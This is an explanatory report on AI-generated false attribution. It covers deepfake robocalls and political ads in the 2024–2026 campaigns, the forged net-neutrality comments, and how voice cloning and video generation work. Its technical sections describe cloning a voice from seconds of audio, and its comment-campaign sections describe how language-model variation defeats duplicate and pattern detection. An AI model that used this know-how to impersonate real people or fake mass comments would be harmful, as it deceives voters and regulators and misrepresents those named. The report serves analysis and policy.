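# AI-made endorsements, quotations and advocacy attributed to real people without their consent

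## What is false attribution, and how does AI produce it?

False attribution is content that presents a real, identifiable person as saying or backing something they did not, without their consent. People practised it long before computers, with forged letters, invented quotations and petitions that used names without permission. Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the range of what a forger can make, because software on public sale can imitate a named person's writing style or voice, or generate video of them. In an early example from January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received an automated phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice before the state's presidential primary. The political consultant Steve Kramer was behind the call, and Ramer (2024) reported that a magician, Paul Carpenter, received $150 for making the recording.

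False attribution matters most in advocacy content, which is any message intended to build support for or opposition to a candidate, policy, product or workplace decision. The names attached to these messages strongly influence people. A voter who has never read a ballot measure may still know which senator, nurse or neighbour supports it, and may reasonably vote on that basis alone.

### Three tests

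Content counts as false attribution if it meets three tests. The audience can recognise a real person by name, face or voice (the identity test). An ordinary viewer would take the content to mean that this person said the words or holds the position (the ascription test). The person did not agree to it (the consent test).

Permission to use someone's voice in one message does not extend to other messages. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill on copies of people's voices and faces, would recognise a licence only if it includes "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses", in the text its sponsors introduced in May. This is also a sensible standard for judging consent outside the law.

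None of the three tests mentions AI, so a quotation invented without it can meet them all. An advertisement that makes heavy use of AI can also fail them, as one from Illinois did in March 2026. Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman running for his old seat, released an endorsement by Bobby Rush, another former congressman. Cancer had damaged Rush's vocal cords. He begins the advertisement in his natural, weakened voice, and then an AI replica of his voice from before the illness takes over.

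Rush is identifiable and the ad plainly ascribes an endorsement to him, so whether the attribution is false depends on what he agreed to. The evidence of his consent is unusually good. In the ad he says, "I've asked the producers to use AI, artificial intelligence, to help me," as quoted in Caldwell's *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns* (2026). A forensic analyst interviewed for CBS News' *Democratic Senate candidates engage in last forum* also pointed to Rush's approval. *Bobby Rush’s voice gets AI boost in Jesse Jackson Jr. campaign ad* (2026) reports that Rush had already used such tools for podcasts and broadcast interviews, had pushed Jackson to run, and defended the ad when a reporter asked about it. So he agreed to both the endorsement and the artificial voice. Neither CBS News nor Caldwell reported who wrote the lines or whether Rush approved each one.

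It probably does not matter who wrote the words. A ghostwritten speech is not a false attribution, because the senator reads the speechwriter's draft and adopts the words by delivering it. But if her staff publish an article under her name that she never saw, on a subject she never discussed with them, the article meets all three tests, whether an aide or a machine wrote it.

Some campaigns now text voters using chatbots that write as the candidate would. The candidate has agreed to the use of the chatbot but cannot have agreed to each sentence. Nathan Rifkin, co-chief executive of the progressive organising firm Scale to Win, warned in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) that people can lead such chatbots "to say some pretty horrific things". The candidate's general permission plausibly covers positions they have told the campaign to promote,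 but it seems unlikely to cover whatever a hostile recipient gets the chatbot to say.

AI can also fake a person's delivery of words that are really theirs. During the contest for the 2025 Republican nomination for governor of New Jersey, Bill Spadea aired ads in which an AI copy of his opponent Jack Ciattarelli's voice read out an anti-Trump statement that Ciattarelli had written in 2015. Ciattarelli's campaign was outraged. Spadea's campaign manager responded that Ciattarelli was not disputing the words, the New Jersey Globe reported. (In 2026, Republican ad-makers similarly had a likeness of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, recite his old posts.) Spadea's side had a point, since Ciattarelli had taken that position. But the recording is still a deepfake, meaning realistic AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or imagery of a real person doing or saying what they did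 not. Ciattarelli never spoke those sentences aloud in that tone, and a listener could easily mistake a view from 2015 for a current one. This is a borderline false attribution, and it becomes a clear one if an editor trims the words or hides their date.

### Parody, invented people and the dead

Obvious parody fails the ascription test, because nobody takes it as a report of what the person thinks. Michigan Public (2026) broadcast part of a political ad in which AI-generated characters repeat "Vote for Cox". Matthew Bierlein, a Republican state representative who co-sponsored Michigan's law on AI in political content, said the ad's makers could easily have shown the same people looking real and saying damaging things. Whether parody is exempt therefore depends on how it is made and who is watching. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune (2026)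 that "lots of people mistake parody for actual content" because they are busy and scrolling quickly. This is a reason to judge ascription by what an ordinary viewer would believe and to give the maker's intention little weight. A parody clip can then become a false attribution if somebody cuts the punchline and reposts the rest.

A synthetic performer, an AI-made human figure that depicts no real person, fails the identity test. *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (Protzmann, 2026) distinguishes such figures from digital replicas, the legal term for computer-made copies of a real person's voice or appearance. An invented nurse praising a skin cream may well deceive buyers, but the advertiser has not faked a real nurse's opinion.

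The same distinction applies to written advocacy. A letter from a made-up "concerned resident" is astroturfing, which is paid or organised advocacy disguised as spontaneous support from ordinary people. If the letter carries a real resident's name without their consent, it is also false attribution. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, Balla and colleagues' study of public comments on US agencies' draft regulations, calls such letters "malattributed comments".

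Videos of the dead are harder to classify. The Star's *Ghost in the machine* (2024) describes AI-made videos in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that show M. Karunanidhi, a party leader who died in 2018, "showering praise" on his son M. K. Stalin, then the state's chief minister. In South First's *Election, AI strategists and borrowed charisma* (2025), one maker of such videos defended them by arguing that viewers know they are artificial, and that parties have always claimed a late leader "would have wanted" this or that and can now show him saying it. This defence overlooks the fact that "he would have wanted" is a claim by a living speaker, whom others can contradict. The video presents the claim as the dead man's own words, and in this case those words praise his heir.

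The Shotline, an American campaign that began in February 2024, makes a better case for family approval. Relatives of people killed with guns supplied recordings, and the campaign used AI copies of the victims' voices to call members of Congress. Northeastern University reports that it made more than 119,000 calls. The script for Joaquin Oliver, who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, includes the words "my parents used AI to re-create my voice to call you", according to March For Our Lives' *Voices lost to gun violence return to call lawmakers with their stories*. A lawmaker who listens that far knows that the demand comes from the parents, so the call only weakly attributes it to Joaquin.

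Even so, a family's permission is not the same as the person's, and families disagree. After the Rev. Jesse Jackson died in February 2026, the Senate candidate Juliana Stratton announced, with no AI involved, that he had endorsed her. *Rev. Jesse Jackson's sons dial back a posthumous endorsement* (ABC News, 2026) reports that one son said he and his mother had never heard of the endorsement, while another said a staff member had released an unfinished draft list. Heirs may be able to license a voice, as the Senate bill would allow, but they cannot agree to a position on the person's behalf. Unless the person left a record of agreeing, a realistic posthumous endorsement lacks consent and counts as a false attribution, even if the family meant it kindly.

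### Text

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. If its input includes samples of someone's articles, or its training data contained many of them, its predictions shift towards that person's vocabulary, rhythm and known opinions. The model can then extend those opinions to subjects the person never discussed, because it only computes a plausible continuation of the text. The result may sound like the person but misrepresent what they believe.

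Writing bulk letters doesn't require imitating anyone in particular. A model can restate one argument a thousand times, varying the length, tone and personal anecdote. Balla and colleagues describe the traditional mass campaign as large numbers of identical or nearly identical comments, which an agency's staff can quickly group. Varied letters lack the matching text that makes this possible. Somebody then adds names from another source, such as a customer file or a membership list. In text, the false attribution therefore often happens outside the AI system, and the request to the model may look like an ordinary writing task.

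### Voice

A voice clone is synthetic speech built to sound like a particular person. Many older systems needed new training for each new speaker. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) traces the change to an encoder from speaker verification, the task of checking whether two recordings come from the same person. The encoder turns a recording into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding. Training makes these lists similar for recordings of the same person and different for recordings of different people, so the numbers come to describe the voice more than the words.

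The speech generator then works much like a language model, except that it predicts small units of sound. In symbols, it estimates

P(yₜ | e, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where e is the speaker embedding, x is the script, and the y terms are the sound units so far. Change x and the same voice reads something else; change e and another voice reads the same script. A further stage turns the units into audible sound. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) follows this design. Its encoder reduces a recording of any length to an embedding of fixed size and needs no transcript. It also works across languages, so a person's speech in one language can steer a clone in another.

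In *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (2026), the embedding is a list of 2,048 numbers that captures nearly all the speaker characteristics the developers wanted, but also unwanted details such as background noise, the clip's length, the exact words and the placing of pauses. A generator with access to those details tends to copy them instead of learning to speak new text, so the developers had to apply a statistical transformation to the embedding before they could train good cloning. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model, from November 2026, whose embedding has 192 numbers. The model can also take the raw clip, which carries the speaker's rhythm and the sound of the room, but the embedding scored higher on likeness to the speaker.

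Voice cloning now requires only seconds of audio. ZONOS3-Mini's developers trained it on reference clips of 1 to 60 seconds. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) alleged, in a complaint about the company Speechify, that its customers could make realistic clones "from just seconds of audio", with little more than a tick-box to confirm consent. By contrast, TechRadar's *A US Congresswoman lost her voice to disease* reported that in 2024 the voice company ElevenLabs used over an hour of recordings and a few days' work to rebuild the voice of Jennifer Wexton, a congresswoman with a degenerative illness. The comparison slightly overstates progress, because Wexton's clone was made carefully and with her approval, and researchers could already clone voices from seconds of audio by 2018.

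A system that skips retraining needs only the time it takes to compute the speech. The cost is harder to estimate, because Carpenter's $150 was a fee for a person's work, though the computing share has certainly not grown since. *RSE-TTS* (2026) presents an English voice-cloning generator with 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. At two bytes each, they take up about a quarter of a gigabyte, which an ordinary laptop can hold. For a short clip, the main expense is probably the time someone spends choosing the words.

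### Video

AI can produce fake video of a person in two main ways. One method starts from existing footage or a photograph and alters the face. The makers of a satirical commercial against Adrian Perkins, then mayor of Shreveport, Louisiana, superimposed his face on an actor's body (Fortune, 2024). The other method animates a still portrait by generating mouth and head movements to fit a soundtrack, often a voice clone.

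The second route generates the whole scene. Many of these models use a process called diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a video matching a written description remains. Recent ones also produce the soundtrack, but a text description alone gives no control over whose voice comes out. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a small change that adds this control. The researchers added one small layer with all its values set to zero, so that it altered nothing at first, and then briefly trained the model to use a reference recording. On a benchmark of 674 pairings of speaker and text, covering 30 speakers, the larger version matched the target voices more closely than five dedicated voice-cloning systems did. A forger can now use one model to produce both picture and sound, which once required separate tools.

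### Three harms

The person named loses control over what they publicly stand for. They may have to explain themselves to an employer or to their own supporters, and every denial repeats the association. Even a flattering ad takes away a candidate's choice of what to say and when. A political action committee based in New York ran ads with a reportedly AI-generated likeness of Brad Cohen, a congressional candidate in New Jersey, and his spokesman said the campaign had no knowledge of the group, according to The New York Sun's *AI-Generated Avatar of Candidate Stars in Ads for New Jersey Congressional Race*.

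False attribution also harms the audience. People treat an endorsement as evidence that someone they trust has considered the matter and taken a side. A fake endorsement appears to provide that evidence but doesn't, and the harm grows as more people believe it.

False attribution can also mislead institutions that count people's views, such as a regulator taking comments, a legislator's office sorting its mail, or a union holding a vote. This can cause harm without deceiving the public, since few outsiders read the letters and the people named may never find out. Free Press, an American media-policy group, pointed to millions of comments that the broadband industry had paid for, sent to the Federal Communications Commission to create a false impression of opposition to net neutrality rules. The group also worried that agencies would respond to such forgeries by discounting genuine mass comments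 too, which would harm the people who really did write in.

A disclaimer, a notice that someone made or altered the content with AI, gives viewers who read and believe it less reason to treat the endorsement as real. It changes nothing for the person named, whose face or voice is still used to promote a cause they did not choose. The commercial against Perkins carried a label, but it still showed him as a schoolboy being scolded by the principal. The Senate bill would therefore rule out a disclaimer as a defence. Protzmann similarly argues that when a commercial advertisement's main message is an endorsement that does not exist, the words "AI-generated" cannot make it true.

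Disclaimers are only a partial remedy, even for the audience, because they usually describe how the content was made but not whether the person agreed to it. Rush's ad disclosed its use of AI, and the endorsement was real, but a forged endorsement could carry the same notice. To distinguish the forgery, the notice would have to add that the person on screen never consented, which few advertisers would want to print. Labels wouldn't help an agency with ten thousand letters either, because they can't confirm that the people named at the bottom sent them.

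## What has happened in election campaigns?

The New Hampshire robocall of January 2024 is unusually well documented, partly because Steven Kramer, who sent it, talked freely once reporters had found him. The call went out on the Sunday evening before a Tuesday primary. A clone of Biden's voice opened with one of his pet phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and asked Democrats to save their vote for the general election. *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024), from the New Hampshire Department of Justice, quotes the message as continuing, "[Y]our vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." The implication was false, since voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

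The call also misused a second person's identity, which did not require AI. According to CyberScoop, recipients saw the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former New Hampshire Democratic official. That would have given a Democrat who checked the number a reason to trust the voice.

Nobody has a firm figure for how many people received the fake Biden robocall. The state attorney general put the number in the thousands. NHPR (2024) reported that Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls, delivered tens of thousands. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) based its $6 million fine on 3,000 calls with a falsified phone number, and Vermont Public's *Political operative linked to AI Biden robocalls facing charges in NH* (2024) counted 13 recipients named in court records. Tens of thousands is probably closest to the true number, and the smaller figures reflect what officials set out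 to prove.

Kramer was a paid consultant to Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden for the nomination, and worked on getting Phillips onto state ballots. Phillips denied knowing about the call and wrote that he was "disgusted", in a post quoted by Georgetown University's Free Speech Project. Kramer said he had acted alone. Carpenter, the magician, told the Associated Press that he had made the recording but not used it, and that he had thought Kramer worked for Biden.

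Kramer said in his defence that he wanted to warn the country about AI. He told Ramer that about $500 had bought $5 million worth of media coverage, and he denied suppressing turnout, pointing out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. The order of events weakens his claim that he meant to warn people. The recording carried no disclaimer, and Kramer came forward only after Carpenter had gone to NBC News. He said he had planned to stay quiet until after the South Carolina primary, so even under his own plan, New Hampshire's voters would not have heard the warning until after they had voted.

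### Slovakia, Argentina and Ireland

A few months earlier, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a fake audio recording spread on social media. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with the journalist Monika Tódová how to rig the vote, including by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Slovakia has a quiet period before elections in which campaigning and much political coverage stop, so the two had little opportunity to rebut it. No one publicly claimed to have made the recording.

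The Argentine case involved a wholly invented endorsement. On the eve of the Buenos Aires city election of 18 May 2025, X accounts sympathetic to President Javier Milei's party circulated a video of Mauricio Macri, a former president who leads a rival party. In it, Macri appeared to announce that his party's lead candidate, Silvia Lospennato, had withdrawn, and to ask her supporters to vote for Milei's candidate, Manuel Adorni. Lospennato was still running, and Macri had not endorsed Adorni. Macri blamed the government's side and complained to the electoral authorities, who ordered X to take the video down. Milei dismissed the complaint.

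In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a video made to look like a bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. It also imitated RTÉ journalists reporting the news. The video circulated on Facebook for some hours before Meta, Facebook's owner, removed it. Connolly complained to the electoral commission and went on to win the election.

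The fakes in New Hampshire, Buenos Aires and Ireland gave voters false information about the election itself, such as that a vote on Tuesday was wasted or that a candidate had left the race. Anyone could quickly disprove these claims, but voters only had to believe them until the polls closed. The makers also needed listeners to believe the recording was real. The American advertisements of 2026 mostly differed in both respects. Sponsors usually put their names to the advertisements, released many of them months before the vote, and sometimes labelled them.

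### The Republican Senate committee's Talarico advertisement

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's campaign arm for Senate races, released an 85-second online ad about James Talarico, then a Texas state representative and the Democratic nominee for the US Senate. *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, by CNN's Dale, gives the most detailed description. In the ad, a lifelike AI version of Talarico faces the camera and reads out posts the real Talarico had written. Most dated from 2021 and concerned transgender issues, race and religion. In one from 2013, he recalled going to a Planned Parenthood event as a teenager.

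Between posts, the figure praises them, saying "Oh, this one is so touching" and later "oh, I love this one too." After a post calling radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, it adds "So true. So true", according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Dale found no evidence that Talarico had ever made the self-praising remarks.

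The ad carried a disclaimer. The words "AI GENERATED" appeared in small type in the bottom right corner for about three seconds near the start. They were then smaller and fainter for more than a minute, the whole time the fake Talarico was talking, and became slightly larger and darker again for the last five seconds. A narrator also called the performance a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and end.

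The committee defended the ad as quotation. A source familiar with its thinking told Dale that the words were Talarico's own and "all we have done is visualize them for voters using a modern tool". The committee's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, said Democrats were panicking at hearing what their candidate had written. But the source had no comment on the remarks the ad invented, which cannot be defended as quotation.

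Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the fake "hyper-realistic" apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture, and doubted that most people would immediately spot it. He missed the disclaimer himself on first viewing, and thought "the average person doom scrolling on X/YouTube is simply not going to notice". He also argued that watching a candidate read old posts aloud "lands differently" from reading them, so the ad could reasonably count as deceptive even where it quoted real posts.

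Farid seems right about this. The same source called AI a "consistently effective" way to highlight what opponents have said. If only the words mattered, screenshots of the posts would have worked as well, so the extra effect must come from the performance, which the committee made up. The label "dramatic reading" doesn't help much either, because normally someone other than the politician gives the reading, and the audience can see that.

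The admiring asides, though short, are the most misleading part of the ad. When his likeness sighs in 2026 over a post from 2021, it gives viewers the impression that he still holds the view, is proud of it, and perhaps finds it moving. The committee had no source for any of that. The asides turn what would have been a borderline false attribution, much like Spadea's use of Ciattarelli's written statement in New Jersey, into a clear one.

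### From Loudoun County to the general election

Local parties could afford the same technique. In February 2026, a month before the NRSC's ad, the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, released three AI-made videos attacking Abigail Spanberger, the state's new Democratic governor. One took real footage of her reply to President Trump's State of the Union address and added generated shots of her claiming to be "working hard to bring in commie socialist Marxism, free stuff for illegals". The committee did not reply when Reuters asked about the videos. The language is so crude that many viewers would have recognised a joke, but placing the false lines inside a real speech that viewers might half remember makes the joke harder to recognise.

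In June, Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit group, posted six AI-made ads mocking Talarico over several days. In *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) checked the ads against his record. One ad put him in a dress and had him sing a version of "My Favorite Things" that included "changing the gender of all your offspring". Another showed him as a dishevelled street preacher declaring that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". A third showed him at the border fence unrolling a mat with the words "Everybody is welcome" for a cheering group of armed, tattooed men.

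Viewers are unlikely to think that Talarico wore the dress, but it is less clear what they concluded about his policies. He had said in an interview on June 8 that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors, which is nearly the opposite of the song's message. The welcome mat came from a real remark in which he compared the southern border to a front porch with a giant welcome mat "and a lock on the door", but the ad left out the lock. An obvious parody can still convey a false claim about what a person supports, and the costume may even help by drawing attention away from the claim. The ads had roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22. An impression is one appearance on one screen, so fewer people than that saw them there. Citizens for Sanity did not answer Tuquero's questions.

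By the autumn this had become a normal way to attack an opponent. In *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, an article for the news site Axios, Solender (2026) surveyed ads in six races. The campaign of Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, showed Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon and reciting, "In the beginning God was non-binary, and he wasn't a Christian." Talarico replied that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race". In Georgia the Senate Leadership Fund, a political action committee aligned with Senate Republicans, ran several ads without a disclaimer that showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments. Ossoff demanded that the committee take them down.

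Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, ran an ad in which an AI-generated Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor, delivered the disclosure: "This ad was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers." The fake Shapiro then boasted of having fast-tracked data centres after taking $5 million in political contributions. The real Shapiro never spoke the disclosure or made the confession that followed. Viewers who catch the disclosure know the footage is fake, but they cannot tell which of the other words, if any, are on record. Shapiro's spokesman called the ad "cheap, dishonest AI bullshit".

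### What Democrats made, and what Republicans did to each other

Democrats used AI too, though the best-known examples are of a different kind. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted a fictional video of Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs, along with other material that Dale judged mostly clear satire. Jasmine Crockett, who lost the Democratic primary to Talarico, released an ad ending with her in front of an enormous crowd. The Texas Tribune reported that Google's chatbot Gemini identified that image as made with Google's AI. When asked about it, her campaign praised the "hundreds of hours of real craft" behind the ad. If AI generated the crowd, the ad was closer to astroturfing than to false attribution, because it named no real supporter.

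Reuters found that, as of March 2026, the Democrats' national committees had not copied the NRSC's approach. After Mike Collins, a Republican congressman hoping to unseat Ossoff, released a deepfake of him, Ossoff's campaign told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would not use deepfakes to misattribute words to opponents. These examples don't establish a fixed difference between the parties, since the most deceptive American case, the Biden robocall, came from a consultant working for a Democrat.

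Republicans also used AI against one another in the party's Texas Senate primary. Paxton's campaign showed Senator John Cornyn dancing happily with Crockett while a narrator said the two were privately "perfectly in step". Cornyn's campaign responded with an AI-made Paxton driving a convertible with women labelled as his mistresses. It also mocked a third candidate, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog", with no disclaimer.

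### How campaigns justify it

Most campaigns that answered reporters defended the content as fair without claiming that the events had happened. Their arguments vary in quality.

Some campaigns and political groups defend these ads by saying they dramatise something on the record. The NRSC made this defence of its ad about Talarico's posts, as did Front Line Action, a political action committee, of its ad about Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan. The El-Sayed ad put him in a made-up family photograph with the podcaster Hasan Piker and showed him playing a board game with cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The group told CNN that the ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements and documented reporting" about him and people linked to him. A spokesman for Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House whose ad used deepfakes of Vladimir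 Putin and Xi Jinping, gave a stricter version of this defence. He told The Texas Tribune that the campaign used AI only for points it could document, disclosed the use clearly and cited its sources so that viewers could check.

Wall's rule is better because it at least lets viewers check the evidence. But documents can support only the claim behind a scene, not its invented details. A campaign can show that a candidate appeared with a controversial podcaster, but no record can support a card reading "Celebrate 9/11" on a table where he never sat, which anyone who remembers the scene will also remember.

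Others said it was satire. Paxton's dancing ad ended with a notice in small type that some of its content was "satire that does not represent real events". That is a reasonable defence of the dance, which looks like a cartoon, but it would be a poor one for the NRSC's ad, whose makers took some care to reproduce the face and voice accurately.

Collins's campaign released a video, set during a government shutdown, in which a deepfake of Ossoff said that he had just voted to prolong the shutdown and couldn't tell whether farmers would suffer because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram". The campaign's spokesperson told Reuters that it would embrace tactics that "pierce through lopsided legacy media coverage". That explains why a campaign would want a deepfake, but it doesn't address whether Ossoff said the line.

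Campaigns also have a practical motive that they rarely state. Dale noted that complaints and news coverage draw more attention to these ads and to whatever they are trying to highlight. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told him that campaigns adopt a rival's tactic "rather than risk a perceived disadvantage". On her account, a campaign could adopt the practice even if it disliked it.

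### How much of it was there?

The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising in the United States. It published its first count of AI-made ads on May 28, 2026, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and its second on September 4, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reported the results of the third count, which ran to October 11, for Fortune in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

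| Count published or ending | Ads found | Estimated spending | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28, 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| September 4, 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| October 11, 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | more than 70% |

The group had found less than $50,000 for the whole 2024 campaign. The Republican share in 2026 was slightly higher still when measured by money, at 83% in September and 88% in October. Democratic sponsors accounted for 18% of the ads in May and 11% in September. The rest came from independents and groups with no clear party.

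The researchers found the ads by following news reports of AI-generated ads, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and having their own staff flag suspicious footage for the team to confirm. The spending figures are estimates from AdImpact, which monitors advertising. The researchers called their totals an undercount every time, because no federal rule requires a label and ordinary uses of AI are hard to see. Michael Franz, one of the research group's directors, said they could catch "the obvious deepfakes" but missed subtler uses.

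This method affects how far the trends can be trusted. The staff had only just begun their own coding in May, so part of the jump from 33 ads to 164 comes from researchers catching up on earlier ads. The real growth was still large, since 20 of the first 33 ads had appeared since the beginning of April. The rise in undisclosed ads may also be partly due to the method, because a search for disclaimers finds labelled ads first and staff add unlabelled ones later, when they watch the footage. The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher than 70%, because unlabelled ads are the easiest to miss.

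The party split could be somewhat exaggerated too. Ads showing a fake opponent are easier to notice, and more likely to make the news, than ads with a generated shot of a factory, and Republicans made many of the ads with fake opponents. But closing a gap of 81% to a small minority would take a great many unnoticed Democratic ads. Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, attributed the gap to Republicans' more favourable view of AI, which makes such ads less risky with their own voters.

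After the election, a larger total of $187 million appeared in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published on November 12 by the journalism site Nieman Lab. Deck wrote that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. He credited a report by Loreben Tuquero for Poynter, the journalism institute that owns PolitiFact, but did not say who did the counting. The total is probably from a later run of the Wesleyan count. Deck put it at more than 3,000 times the spending in 2024, which fits Wesleyan's figure of under $50,000 for that year. Because this origin is an inference, the October total is safer to cite.

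None of these sums measures false attribution. They include every ad in which the researchers detected AI, and as Rogelberg noted, that ranges from a generated handshake in place of stock footage to a candidate's likeness. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, ran an AI-made ad in which the Tooth Fairy can't afford to pay children for their teeth, and it attributed no words to any real person. The May and September releases do not separate ads like this from deepfakes of named people. The sums also cover only paid advertising, so they would miss a robocall like Kramer's and probably most clips that a party or supporter posts for free. The $137 million shows how fast campaigns took up the technology, but how much of it paid for false attributions is unknown.

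### Invented endorsements are rarer than invented confessions

Some forgeries show a person the audience trusts supporting the forger's side, as in the Macri video. Others show an opponent saying something meant to put voters off, as in the Talarico, Spanberger, Ossoff and Shapiro ads. The Biden robocall falls between the two, because it abused Democrats' trust in Biden to keep them at home rather than to win their votes for anyone.

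In the documented American campaigns, fabricated statements attributed to opponents are much more common than fake endorsements. Solender's survey covered three Senate races, two for governor and one for the House, and described no ad in which a respected figure falsely backed the sponsor's candidate. The ads with Brad Cohen's likeness in New Jersey come closest, but the person faked was the candidate himself. Journalists selected these cases rather than counting all of them, and they could easily miss a fake endorsement shared in private messages. Still, the difference is big enough that better counting would probably not reverse it.

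A plausible reason for this is that a false endorsement is useless once the audience knows it is false. The supposed endorser, who usually has a large following, can deny it the same day, so it suits someone who publishes anonymously just before a vote. A fake confession can keep some of its force as ridicule even when everyone knows it is fake, so a campaign can put its name on it, label it as AI-made and run it for months. Campaigns can also get real endorsements by asking for them, but opponents will not agree to read their own most damaging old posts on camera.

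Some of the 2026 ads invented an endorsement that the candidate would not want. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), observed that AI let Republicans show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. This tactic is probably most useful in a Republican primary, where a Democrat's approval can ruin a candidate's chances. The ad that showed Cornyn dancing with Crockett is one example. Franz gave another from the race for governor of Maine, in which an ad showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. Such a picture misrepresents both the candidate and Obama, who was not running.

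## What has happened with public comments, letters and quotations?

A forged letter to a regulator or legislator usually carries a name the recipient has never heard of. The forger needs thousands of these names because the letters are meant to show how many people agree, whereas each of the 2026 campaign ads needed only one or two famous faces.

The biggest known case predates generative AI. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. US agencies generally have to invite public comments on a draft rule and consider the relevant ones. This proposal drew more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

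Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million comments for repealing net neutrality, or about 49 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted over 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality, and another 1.6 million on that side came from a source that James's office could not identify.

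The industry's comments are the clearest false attributions because, as Law and Crime reported, they used real people's names and personal details without their consent. The group's campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. These firms copied names and addresses they already held and said the people had agreed to join the campaign. One used details stolen in a data breach and posted online.

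The FCC had no duty to follow the majority view in the comments. The campaign's internal documents show that its organisers paid for large numbers of comments to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for a repeal he already favoured. The commission voted 3–2 for the repeal that December.

### What language models changed

Investigators could uncover the 2017 campaigns because the comments were so repetitive. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, notes that only 6% of the comments to the FCC were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total.

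Some campaigns tried to vary their wording. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, describes one that produced 1.3 million comments by swapping synonyms. A sentence might have eight slots, each with three interchangeable phrases, such as "I strongly", "I want to" and "I'd like to" for the first. That gives 3⁸, or 6,561, versions of one sentence, and combining several such sentences multiplies the total. But the slots always come in the same order, so once an analyst has identified them, a single search pattern finds every version.

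Letters that a language model has varied have no such slots, so a pattern search fails on them just as a search for duplicates does. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, saw this in 2021, arguing that James had caught a relatively crude scheme and that AI was removing the crudeness. What remains is mostly outside the text, such as the sending address, the time of submission and the person whose name is at the bottom. (Software that tries to recognise AI writing is another option, with errors of its own.)

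Two early experiments tested whether officials and ordinary readers would notice machine-written comments. In October 2019 Weiss further trained GPT-2, a small and freely available language model from OpenAI, on earlier public comments. Over four days his program submitted 1,001 comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. These made up 55% of the 1,810 comments the federal website received, and he then withdrew them. He also had 108 people practise on easier examples and then sort a selection of comments into human and machine. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing.

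In 2020 Kreps and Kriner tried something similar on about 7,200 state legislators. Student assistants wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, GPT-3 (a later OpenAI model) generated similar ones, and a program sent 32,398 emails in all. Legislators answered the GPT-3 letters only about two percentage points less often than the students' letters. Response rates did not differ significantly on three issues, including gun control, but the gap reached about four points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

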